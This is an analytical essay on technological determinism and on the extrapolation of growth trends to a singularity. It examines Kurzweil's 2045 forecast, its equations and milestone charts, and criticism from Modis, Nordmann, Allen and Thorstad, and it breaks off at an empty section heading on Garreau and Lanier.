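# Does technology set its own course? Determinism, human agency and the extrapolation of trends to a singularity

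## What the dispute is about

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own, that it drives social change, or both. Its opponents hold that people decide which technologies to build, how fast to adopt them and what to use them for. In their view, people make these choices mostly without central direction, by buying or refusing a product, voting for a law, or keeping or dropping a habit. Historians and social theorists have long argued over this. The dispute also matters to forecasters, because some writers believe that they can predict technology's future from its past and that it will lead to a *singularity*, a point at which change becomes so fast, usually through machines smarter than people, that nobody can foresee life beyond it.

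The picture phone is an everyday example. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, wrote in The Technium that one can argue either that it was inevitable or that it was not and might never really arrive, since at the time he saw only minor use of it on Skype. The COVID-19 pandemic then made video calls a normal way to hold a meeting or see a grandparent. A determinist can treat the earlier years as a delay before an inevitable outcome. An opponent can answer that the equipment was available but people mostly declined to use it until a public-health emergency changed their minds. Both accounts fit the facts, which suggests that the question is too coarse when put this way.

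### Three claims under one name

Few people call themselves technological determinists. Social scientists mostly apply the label to others, and it covers at least three claims that a person can hold separately. The first is that each invention prepares the way for the next, in a sequence that no society chose. The second is that technology shapes society more than the reverse. The third is that no one's intentions control the results.

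In *Futuristic Scenarios and Human Nature*, the sociologist Ullica Segerstrale recalls that Thomas Edison first developed the phonograph to record the dying wishes of important men, and that it became a machine for music and mass entertainment. The result escaped the inventor's intention, but customers brought it about by wanting music, so the case is poor evidence that the machine had a direction of its own. Segerstrale also points out that determinists and people who believe in human choice may each be cheerful or terrified about technology.

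The political scientist Bruce Bimber divided determinism differently, into three senses, in an essay for *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx. His *nomological* sense (from the Greek for law) is the strictest. It holds that, given the laws of nature and existing technology, only one course of development is possible, and society has to adapt to it. This combines the claim about order with the claim about influence and gives culture no role in either. In the *normative* sense, technology rules a society whose members have let efficiency and productivity replace political and ethical argument. Because people allowed this to happen, they could in principle reverse it. The *unintended consequences* sense is the claim about control, that even careful, well-meaning people cannot foresee what a technology will do.

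Bimber thought that only the nomological sense should be called determinism, and he seems to be right. If a society follows its technology because it values efficiency above everything else, its values determine its course. Nor are surprising outcomes evidence of determinism, since a world governed by chance would be full of them. But very few historians of technology defend the nomological sense. Much of what is called determinism in public argument is a claim in one of the weaker senses, stated as confidently as if it were the nomological one.

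### From Marx to Winner

The modern debate starts with Karl Marx, who wrote in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord", and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. This is doubtful as history. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites work by the medievalist Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills, because a central water mill made it easier to extract dues from the peasants. Marx's readers still dispute whether he meant the remark as a general theory. Just before it, he describes people *acquiring* new productive forces and changing their social relations as they do so, which gives people a more active role than the remark alone suggests.

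The American economist Thorstein Veblen, who probably gave the idea its name, argued early in the twentieth century that work with machines changes how people think. In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn added the notion of *cultural lag*, the delay before law and custom adjust to new inventions. In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French philosopher Jacques Ellul widened the subject from machines to "technique", meaning all methods that people adopt for their efficiency, in politics as much as in factories. That puts him close to Bimber's normative sense. Kelly borrows his phrase for the determinist picture, a "self-propelling, self-sustaining, ineluctable flow", from the critic Langdon Winner. But Winner also compared modern societies to sleepwalkers, which suggests that they could wake up and change course.

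In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) made an unusually careful case for determinism, arguing separately that inventions come in a set order and that they shape society. He believed no society could reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. He noted that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, as if they were working along a common frontier. Most advances are small steps, and nobody experimented with electricity in 1500. He thought many scientists would be willing to say in general terms what technology will be capable of in 25 or even 50 years. He saw two constraints behind this pattern. People cannot build what nobody yet understands, and they cannot build it in quantity until other industries can supply the parts. James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great difficulty getting a piston to fit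 its cylinder, and a steam-engine industry had to wait for a metalworking industry.

This is decent evidence that technological development is constrained, but much weaker evidence that it follows a single path. Even if some inventions must come before others, several different ones might be possible next. Simultaneous invention may also show that several inventors were responding to the same demand. Heilbroner knew that arguments about sequences are easy to construct after the fact, and he claimed only that a rough order was plausible enough to deserve study. He also said that knowing the order of inventions doesn't tell us when they will occur.

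He claimed less about technology's social effects. A steam-driven factory needs workers who keep strict hours at one site, and managers to supervise them, whoever owns it. But the Soviet Union's technology was much like that of capitalist countries, so Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. Heilbroner also repeated a warning from S. C. Gilfillan, who studied invention, that engineers credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, although Japan had women office workers and made little use of typewriters. Society also influenced technology. Manufacturers in France and then in England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the system failed in both countries for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government backed it, labour was expensive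 and no guild tradition hindered it.

Heilbroner called his resulting position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James. A hard determinist holds that once a device arrives in a society, certain consequences follow, whatever that society is like. A soft determinist still counts technology as a powerful cause, but allows that its effects also depend on social conditions, which influence whether people adopt it and how they use it. The soft version is far easier to defend. It is also hard to refute, because determinism, if softened far enough, differs from its denial only in emphasis.

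Heilbroner concluded that determinism is itself a product of history. He argued that machines seem to control people in a particular period, when markets and science keep generating technical change but the institutions for guiding it are still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until public control over technology was far greater than it was in 1967. If he is right, determinism describes a condition that a society can leave.

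### What a person can accept and reject

So Heilbroner accepted a fixed order of inventions, hedged on their social effect and regarded the lack of control as temporary. Other combinations are equally coherent. The historian Thomas Hughes held that influence changes direction over time, since people can shape a young technology fairly freely but have much less control over it after they have laid out their cities around it, as Americans did with the car. In *Prevail*, Joel Garreau reports the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's view that technology may well be on a curve but its impact on society is not.

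Lelia Green defends the opposing thesis in *Technological determinism is wrong*, holding that technology is "only ever a second-order factor" and that culture is always the key to change. Her example is the personal computer. The familiar story of a visionary businessman bringing an industrial machine into the home omits the wartime codebreaking and Cold War money behind the machine, including the US Defense Department's support for experiments in getting computers to communicate. This history is good evidence that society shaped computing, but it doesn't show that ordinary people did. A defence department acting out of fear of a rival is a social cause, yet the average citizen had about as little say over it as over any inner logic of machines. The case for bottom-up agency, the power of many people acting without central direction, therefore needs more than evidence that culture came first.

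Counterexamples to determinism can also fail. The short essay *technological inevitability* (2008) dismisses determinism partly because some technologies never fully developed, citing the water mill in the ancient world and the Betamax video recorder. But medieval Europe did take up the water mill, so the ancient case is evidence against a fixed date for an invention's adoption, but not against a fixed order of inventions. Betamax lost to VHS, another cassette format that did the same job. A better counterexample would be a working technology that people gave up without replacing it.

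The predictability of a trend also doesn't show whether people could change it. The 8.15 train leaves at 8.15 on most days because a company has planned it and a crew turns up. An observer could fit a trend to years of departures without learning whether anyone was free to change the timetable. The same doubt applies to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) quotes an IBM research head, Randy Isaac, who regarded it as "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil himself sees something deeper in it, but the curve looks the same on either reading.

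### Four ways to extend a curve

Extrapolation means forecasting by extending a curve that fits past data. Heilbroner was unwilling to go beyond a claim about order, but a forecaster who extrapolates also makes a claim about speed and usually gives a date. The date depends heavily on which curve the forecaster picks. In the formulas below, *A* is the quantity at the start and *t* is the number of years since then.

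| Growth | Behaviour | Formula | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds the same amount *b* every year | A + bt | No |
| Exponential | Doubles every *T* years | A · 2^(t/T) | No |
| Hyperbolic | Doubles in ever shorter times as year *D* approaches | A · D / (D − t) | Yes, at t = D |
| Logistic | Doubles about every *T* years at first, then levels off at a ceiling *K* | K / (1 + (K/A − 1) · 2^(−t/T)) | No |

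Exponential growth becomes enormous but is still finite on any date, whereas hyperbolic growth exceeds every finite limit as it approaches a particular date. Suppose a quantity growing hyperbolically starts at 1 and *D* is two years. It reaches 2 after one year, 4 after a year and a half, and 8 after a year and three quarters. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the two years, and at the end of the second year the formula divides by zero.

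A quantity can double faster and faster without becoming infinite at any finite date. By Kurzweil's figures, computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He calls this "double" exponential growth, meaning that the rate of exponential growth itself rises exponentially. With such growth, the doubling times eventually shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series has no limit, so the quantity keeps growing but never becomes infinite. In hyperbolic growth the proportions are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 2, so the quantity becomes infinite after twice the first doubling time.

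The logistic curve causes the most trouble in practice, because its early part is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years. A logistic curve with the same start, the same early pace and a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 31, and a measurement error of a few per cent would hide the difference. After ten years the two stand at 1,024 and about 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and about 970. A forecaster with only the first five years of data cannot tell from the data which curve the quantity is following. That requires knowing what would impose a ceiling, such as the size of an atom or the number of possible customers.

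Raising the ceiling a thousandfold, to a million, delays the point where the curve bends by only about ten years, because ten yearly doublings multiply a quantity by roughly a thousand. A forecaster who overlooks even a very distant ceiling may therefore be wrong within a decade or so. A sceptic who is certain that a ceiling exists, but cannot say within a factor of a thousand where it lies, is not justified in predicting when growth will stop.

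### Two meanings of "linear"

Kurzweil and his critics each accuse the other side of thinking in straight lines, and they mean different things by it. Kurzweil's complaint is about pace. Most people, he argues, take an "intuitive linear" view: they assume that change will go on at its present rate, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight to anyone living on it. When a fellow panellist put self-replicating nanotechnology a hundred years away, Kurzweil answered that this was a reasonable estimate at today's rate of progress, but that the rate doubles every decade, so that a century's worth would take only 25 years. (If the rate rises smoothly it takes about 30. His figure comes out if the rate jumps to double at the start of each decade.)

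Critics object to linear extrapolation, by which they mean extending a fitted trend unchanged past the last data point. Steady exponential growth can be extended this way because it appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications (10 to 100 to 1,000). Lanier (2000), in his *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, objects that exponential growth may still run into a boundary, and that whoever selects the points can get the curve he wants. For example, someone who plotted Sputnik, the Apollo missions, the space shuttle and then the Mars failures of the day could make space exploration appear to be winding down for good.

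The word doesn't quite fit Kurzweil, because his plot of 49 calculating machines and computers curves upward even on logarithmic paper. The objection applies whatever the shape, though, since he extends the curve too. He accepts that particular methods of computing reach their limits, but he expects a new one to take over each time, and that expectation is his main disagreement with Lanier.

In *The Invisible Future*, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid make a related point about what they call "in-the-tunnel" prediction. Forecasters who consider only technical development, and ignore the surroundings in which people develop and deploy a technology, will see the course they predict as unavoidable. Brown and Duguid give the example of the household nuclear power pack, which never arrived. R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, had predicted atomic power in the home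 in 1940.

### What "singularity" means

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, explains that the function in his case is the rate of progress.

The proposed mechanism for a singularity comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended.

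Good's argument depends on feedback, with each machine improving its successor, rather than on extrapolating a trend. But each improvement may be harder than the last. If every generation gained half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first. Whether self-improvement runs away or levels off depends on how the difficulty grows, which Good's definition does not address.

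In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" for Good's mechanism, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the runaway that follows. He described it as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. To date the event, however, Vinge had to extrapolate from the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

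Kurzweil, who puts the singularity in 2045, uses the word more loosely, for the nearly vertical stretch of an exponential curve. He grants that mathematically there is no rupture and growth rates remain finite. His singularity is how change looks to people who can no longer keep up with it. Of the four formulas above, only the hyperbolic one contains a singularity in the strict sense.

Vinge was a determinist about whether the singularity would arrive, but not about how it would turn out. He wrote that if it can happen, it will, because competition would defeat any law against it. But he also wrote that humans set it off and are free to choose the initial conditions. He compared the event to an avalanche, which a small push can start, and admitted that it may not be clear what the right push is.

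## Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045

Kurzweil tried to calculate the date of the singularity, which Vinge had estimated by a rough extrapolation from computer hardware. He set out his reasoning in the 2001 essay, expanded it in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and returned to it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to follow in 2045, and he has kept to both dates for about two decades.

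### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law covers all evolution, and he counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Each stage produces more capable methods, which bring the next stage sooner. Engineers, for instance, design new computers with software that runs on the old ones. In a second feedback, people put more money and effort into a method as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises. By his account, the first steps of life took billions of years, and the main steps of the Cambrian explosion, when animal body plans diversified, took tens of millions. By 2001, a basic change of method in technology took only a few years.

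No single technology can keep this up, so the law depends on one method replacing another. Kurzweil calls each method a "paradigm", with its own logistic curve, or S-curve. He counts five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected flat circuits to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

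Kurzweil argues that a successor will always turn up because an evolutionary process draws on its own past results and on the variety around it, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. A critic might expect technology's exponential growth to end, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat when they run out of food, but in his view ingenuity and changing markets do not run out that way. He grants that matter and energy set a final limit on computing, but by his models that limit will not matter in this century.

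This is the weakest part of the law, because there have been only four past replacements, and they give little evidence about timing. If the next paradigm arrived twenty years late, the law would still hold loosely, but every date Kurzweil derives from it would be wrong.

### The model, equation by equation

The model appears in the 2001 essay and, more carefully, in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). *V* is the computing power that a given sum buys, *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *t* is time. The *c*'s are constants. Kurzweil first assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

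V = c₁W

He then assumes that people add to that knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have:

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, which makes its growth exponential:

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

So far the doubling time is constant, but in his data it shrinks. To account for this he adds *N*, the spending on computing, assumes that it also grows exponentially, and makes the growth of knowledge depend on both:

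N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

After substitution, dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W, and the solution has an exponential inside an exponential:

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · e^(c₄t))

That is the double exponential of the previous section. (The essay's version, V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), is not one, although Kurzweil calls it that. Its exponent simplifies to a multiple of t², which speeds up more slowly. The book has the right formula.)

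The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Kurzweil calls it conservative, because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. The roboticist Hans Moravec had modelled this multiplication in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), where each added unit of knowledge W multiplies computing power V, so that V = e^W. If computers then do all the research, dW/dt = e^W, and knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec reduced the model to dx/dt = x^a, where the outcome depends on the exponent *a*. If *a* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *a* is even slightly larger, x reaches infinity in a finite time, which is a true singularity. Starting from x = 1, this takes 10 units of time when *a* is 1.1 and 100 when *a* is 1.01. If *a* is below 1, growth eventually falls behind every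 exponential.

In his appendix, Kurzweil works through the cases of explosive growth and rejects them, partly because the data fit a double exponential and partly because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. That is reasonable, but it means he chose the exponent rather than measuring it.

The spending equation has a worse problem. In this model the growth rate of computing power is proportional to *N*, the amount spent on computing. The doubling time fell to a third of its length over the twentieth century, so spending should have roughly tripled. But there was hardly a computing industry in 1910, and by 2005 the world was spending about a trillion dollars a year on computation, according to the appendix. Each dollar must have added far less to the growth rate at the end of the century than at the beginning. Several of Kurzweil's critics rely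 on such diminishing returns. His equations have no term for them, so they don't explain the century's growth, though his curve may describe it well.

### From the price of computing to 2045

To get dates, Kurzweil fits a double exponential to the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This gives about one calculation every 28 hours for 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second for 2000. In 2001 he estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The book uses 10^16. On the curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power in 2023, and one cent buys it in 2037. By 2049, the curve has $1,000 buying the equivalent of ten billion brains.

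Even a large error in the estimate for the brain could leave these dates little changed. The appendix gives 10^19 calculations per second as the requirement for simulating neurons in finer detail, and a thousandfold increase delays the 2023 date by only eight or nine years. The dates depend more on the shape of the growth curve. If computing power per dollar had doubled every two years from 2000 onwards, $1,000 would not have bought enough to match a brain until about 2044.

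The hardware part of the forecast has held up fairly well. In a recent talk, reproduced on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that computing per dollar had grown 75 quadrillion times since 1939, or about 56 doublings. The fitted curve reaches that level in 2021 or 2022, so by his own figures the industry is at most a few years behind it.

He says in the same talk that he used the price data in 1999 to predict human-level machine intelligence by 2029. But he accepts that hardware is not enough. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the book's argument about how the software would be developed. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were each doubling about once a year, and researchers were quickly turning the data into working models. Kurzweil concluded that they would understand the brain well enough to copy its methods by the late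 2020s, when a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that a judge could not tell it from a person. As AI Impacts points out, he never compared how many years the software and the hardware would each take, so the two might not have been ready at the same time.

Kurzweil bases the 2045 date on how much computing power he expects money to buy. In the early 2030s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second. Annual spending of $1 trillion, a billion times as much, would then add 10^26 calculations per second each year, which he takes to be the capacity of all living human brains together. He doesn't call this the singularity, because he thinks the change will not yet be profound enough. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second, so one year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He chooses 2045 because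 he considers that a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability.

Only the last step is an inference about society. The earlier steps concern how much computing people will be able to buy. The arithmetic does not show that a billion is the right multiple, and AI Impacts asks why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. The amount of computing available also does not determine what people will do with it. They might use most of it for video, or for research that yields little.

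The date also looks more like a judgement about when computing will have become overwhelming than the result of the calculation that is supposed to produce it. The appendix gives 2049, not the mid-2040s, as the year when $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second. Kurzweil had earlier spoken of multiplying human intelligence a billionfold by 2045, but the publisher's description of his 2024 book gives the figure as a millionfold. On his curve, a thousandfold difference amounts to about seven years at that stage, yet the date is the same.

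### Why the milestones lead to the present

The book also plots the major events of biological and technological evolution in a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows the time until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, was well placed to criticise Kurzweil's work. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) recalls that he came upon the subject himself ten years earlier and at first thought he had discovered it. In his view, Kurzweil's work lacks scientific rigour because it defines terms imprecisely, checks data poorly and doesn't estimate the uncertainties. A list of milestones is especially vulnerable to these problems, because somebody has to decide whether the printing press and the World Wide Web are events of the same rank.

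An example shows how much can depend on that decision. Suppose two chroniclers, one writing in the year 1000 and one in 2000, each list the great events of history. Both know the recent past best, so each picks four events, from about ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand years before their own time.

| Years before the chronicler's present | Date for the chronicler of 1000 | Date for the chronicler of 2000 | Years until the next event |
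|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 9000 BC | about 8000 BC | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | about AD 1 | 1000 | 900 |
| 100 | 900 | 1900 | 90 |
| 10 | 990 | 1990 | (none listed) |

The gap is always nine tenths of the distance back to the event. If *d* is the distance, then log(gap) = log(0.9) + log(*d*), which is a straight line on log-log paper. Both chroniclers therefore draw the same line, even if their lists have no events in common. Each will also see the gaps shrink towards zero as they approach his own time, and may conclude that something extraordinary is about to happen.

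The acceleration Kurzweil describes could still be real. Events spaced evenly, one every century, would give a flat line, so the chart does rule out some histories. But it can't distinguish between change speeding up and an observer knowing less about the more distant past. One test would be to plot lists that people compiled in 1800 or 1900 and see whether their lines also ended at the date of writing.

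Two journalists found the same weakness in Kurzweil's graph. Kevin Drum, in Washington Monthly, extended the line from where Kurzweil had stopped to the present day, and complained that the singularity should be imminent rather than 40 years away. Kelly took this up in The Technium, arguing that the singularity always falls "now" on any log-log graph of this kind.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear, and even then must check that new paradigms are available to sustain the trend. He is right about the axes, because on a logarithmic scale of years ago the present lies infinitely far to the right and the future can't be plotted. But he also wrote that the only point of these charts is that there has been acceleration, so the milestones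 provide no support for 2045.

### S-curve or a chain of S-curves

Modis's other objection is that exponential growth never lasts. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) argues that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. He uses this to challenge one of Kurzweil's favourite expressions, the "knee of the curve". In the first chapter of his 2005 book, available from The Kurzweil Library, Kurzweil describes the knee as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it becomes explosive. Modis argues that the knee can come no later than about 13 per cent of the way to the ceiling, because beyond that point the S-curve visibly falls below the exponential. In a book chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) concludes that the growth left after the knee is only about ten times the growth already achieved.

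This argument is too simple. An exponential curve has no knee of its own, because changing the scale of the graph moves the apparent bend. Kurzweil conceded in his reply to Kelly that the curve looks the same everywhere, and he uses "knee" to mean the point where people start to notice the trend. That point depends on how the trend affects their lives, so it can't be used to estimate the trend's ceiling. Modis gets his factor of ten by redefining the knee as the point where the S-curve starts to bend.

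Kurzweil's general answer is that each technology follows its own S-curve and that these curves form a chain. When Lanier accused him of choosing points to fit the curve, Kurzweil replied that adding more machines to the graph only makes the trend clearer and reveals this chain. This is a good answer for computing, because nobody is likely to find a calculator from 1901 that outperforms a computer from 2001 at the same price. It is much weaker for the milestones, which have no price or speed to measure.

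Modis has tested his own view. In 2002 he fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to his milestones. Nearly two decades later, he wrote in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the exponential curve had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but that he could see none. The logistic curve predicted the next milestone in about 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. According to the publisher's summary of his 2012 chapter, continued exponential change would bring more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century.

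Modis chooses what counts as a milestone, so someone else could add the smartphone or the neural network and keep the trend exponential. His curve is also steeper than Kurzweil's. Kurzweil estimates that the twentieth century saw about 25 years of progress at the pace of 2000 and that this pace doubles every decade, so 2025 should have brought nearly six years' worth. But that is still almost a quarter of the progress made in the whole twentieth century, which included antibiotics, aeroplanes and the computer. Even someone very impressed by recent AI would find it hard to believe that one year brought so much.

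### From a trend to a transformed society

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann (2008) doubts that the acceleration Kurzweil extrapolates ever occurred. He compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly the growth of computing and the contraceptive pill. He chose these milestones as freely as Kurzweil chose his. The mortality figure is better evidence because it is based on counted deaths, although such a large fall left less for later generations to gain.

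Nordmann's argument against inferring a transformation from a trend is stronger. In 2002 a person could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain-machine interface, and by 2006 the rate was 40 bits a minute, or five letters. Enthusiasts extended the trend and expected communication as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objects that the method was limited by the intense concentration each bit demanded, which the bit rate doesn't measure. To remove that limit, researchers would have to know far more about how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain. He makes the same point about laboratory chips that take many measurements from a drop of blood. Doctors already have more data than they can use, and faster measurement won't produce a diagnosis until biologists understand what the measurements mean.

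In both cases the graph shows a different quantity from the one that matters, and the same is true of Kurzweil's 2045 forecast. Kurzweil had answered the general charge before Nordmann wrote, arguing that a smooth trend can have sudden social effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million looked identical on a logarithmic plot, but it changed ordinary life. He also argued that competition carries technology into society, and wrote in 2001 that to stop this "we would have to repeal capitalism". At his own speech-recognition company, each slightly more intelligent version sold better, and customers wouldn't take versions two generations old even for free.

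The internet example shows that a social transformation can follow a threshold on a curve, but not how to find that threshold beforehand. Competition explains why firms keep improving their products, but it also means that customers decide what gets improved through what they pay for. Kurzweil treats customer demand as a constant force in one direction.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil made a more testable inference from technology to society. He wrote that the boom of the 1990s was not a bubble, that recessions would probably be short and shallow, and that the economy's underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. He calculated that share prices should triple as soon as investors understood this. The American growth rate has not doubled since then, and the recession that began in 2007 was neither short nor shallow. Modis reported in the 2012 chapter that American GDP was no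 longer growing even exponentially. Kurzweil was roughly right that computing power would keep rising steeply but wrong about its effect on the economy, and his 2045 forecast depends on his being right about both.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software half of the forecast in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or build something equivalent from scratch. A detailed understanding by 2045 would require science to accelerate enormously, but Allen and Greaves saw reasons to expect it to slow. As scientists learn more about a complicated natural system, they find that it is more complicated than they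 thought, and each further advance requires more specialised knowledge. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book and had ignored its arguments. The relevant argument, which he had also summarised for Kelly, is that the genome contains the brain's design and compresses to only about 30 to 100 million bytes. Kurzweil infers that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, because development repeats the same patterns. Scientists would then need to understand these patterns rather than every connection.

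It's a good reply to anyone who thinks that researchers must catalogue the brain synapse by synapse. But a short description can be hard to understand, just as a compressed file is harder to read than the original. The genome also does nothing without a living cell, and a newborn brain needs years of experience before it can do most of what interests Kurzweil.

Since 2011 the argument has lost some of its importance, because AI companies trained artificial neural networks on vast quantities of text and other data without first working out how the brain does the same things. The complexity brake may well have slowed neuroscience, but it didn't stop AI from improving. This progress doesn't do much to vindicate Kurzweil either. In his 2006 reply he allowed that brain science was only one source of intelligent software, but he relied on it to show that the software would exist in time. He was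 much closer to what happened when he expected computers to learn by reading, and the cheap computing he predicted was essential to training these systems.

### The intelligence explosion is a separate argument

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on these curves. The philosopher David Chalmers stated it most carefully in an article, and he answered 26 commentaries on that article in *The Singularity*. In outline, he argues that people will eventually build a machine as intelligent as they are, that such a machine will be able to help build a better one, and that this can continue unless something prevents it. His argument could still hold if the price of computing stopped falling, provided that machines could still find better software. Further falls in price would not guarantee that anyone builds a machine that can design its successor.

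In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil describes machines that redesign themselves in ever quicker cycles, but he gets the year 2045 by extrapolating from the falling price of computing.

Chalmers's argument holds only if a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Another philosopher, David Thorstad, thinks this is unlikely. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and the semiconductor industry has had to employ many more researchers to keep Moore's law going. Research also has bottlenecks, because a machine that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for an experiment to finish or a factory to open. Energy and materials are limited, and past increases in computing power have often brought much smaller increases in what machines could do. Thorstad adds that such an extraordinary prediction needs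 far better evidence than its supporters have offered.

A defender of the forecast can accept that ideas get harder to find but suggest that research effort might grow faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of a system's ability takes three times as much research as the one before. A fixed staff of human researchers would then need three times as long for each doubling. But if each doubling also lets the machines do four times as much research in a given time, by working faster and in more copies, the next doubling takes only three quarters as long and progress accelerates. If each doubling lets them do only twice as much, the next takes one and a half times as long and progress slows.

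This is the best reply to Thorstad, because most of the evidence for his first objection comes from a time when people did the research. That evidence is relevant to the figure of three in the example but not to the four. His point about bottlenecks does apply to the four, since a million copies of a researcher who share one laboratory can't do the work of a million researchers. Physical limits would eventually end the process, but if they lie far above human ability, an explosion could happen well before then. Neither side has measured both numbers, and Kurzweil's price curve doesn't supply them.

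### How his dated predictions have turned out

Kurzweil often cites his forecasting record, which he graded himself. 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) reports his marks for the predictions he published in 1999 about 2009. Of 147 predictions, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His usual figure of 86 per cent counts the first two groups as correct.

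Kurzweil counted a prediction as "essentially correct" if it came true in 2010 or 2011. He argued that he had made the predictions by decade, so a year or two should not matter. Without this allowance, his share of correct predictions is 78 per cent. He marked himself wrong on self-driving cars, but said that Google's had already covered more than 200,000 miles in traffic.

Another grader might well arrive at a different figure. A prediction that people will commonly use some device doesn't specify how many people, so the grader has to decide afterwards. Forecasters who grade their own predictions are likely to resolve doubtful cases in their own favour. The percentage also gives easy and hard predictions equal weight. To judge whether 86 per cent is impressive, one would need to compare it with how an ordinary engineer of 1999 would have done on the same list.

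PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that Kurzweil, interviewed about his 2024 book, stood by 2029 as the date for human-level machine intelligence. Progress in AI has made that date look far less eccentric than it did in 2005. If it proves right, it will be the most impressive of his successful predictions, but the 2045 forecast will still depend on his guess about how much computing it takes to transform a society.

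## The Prevail Scenario of Garreau and Lanier

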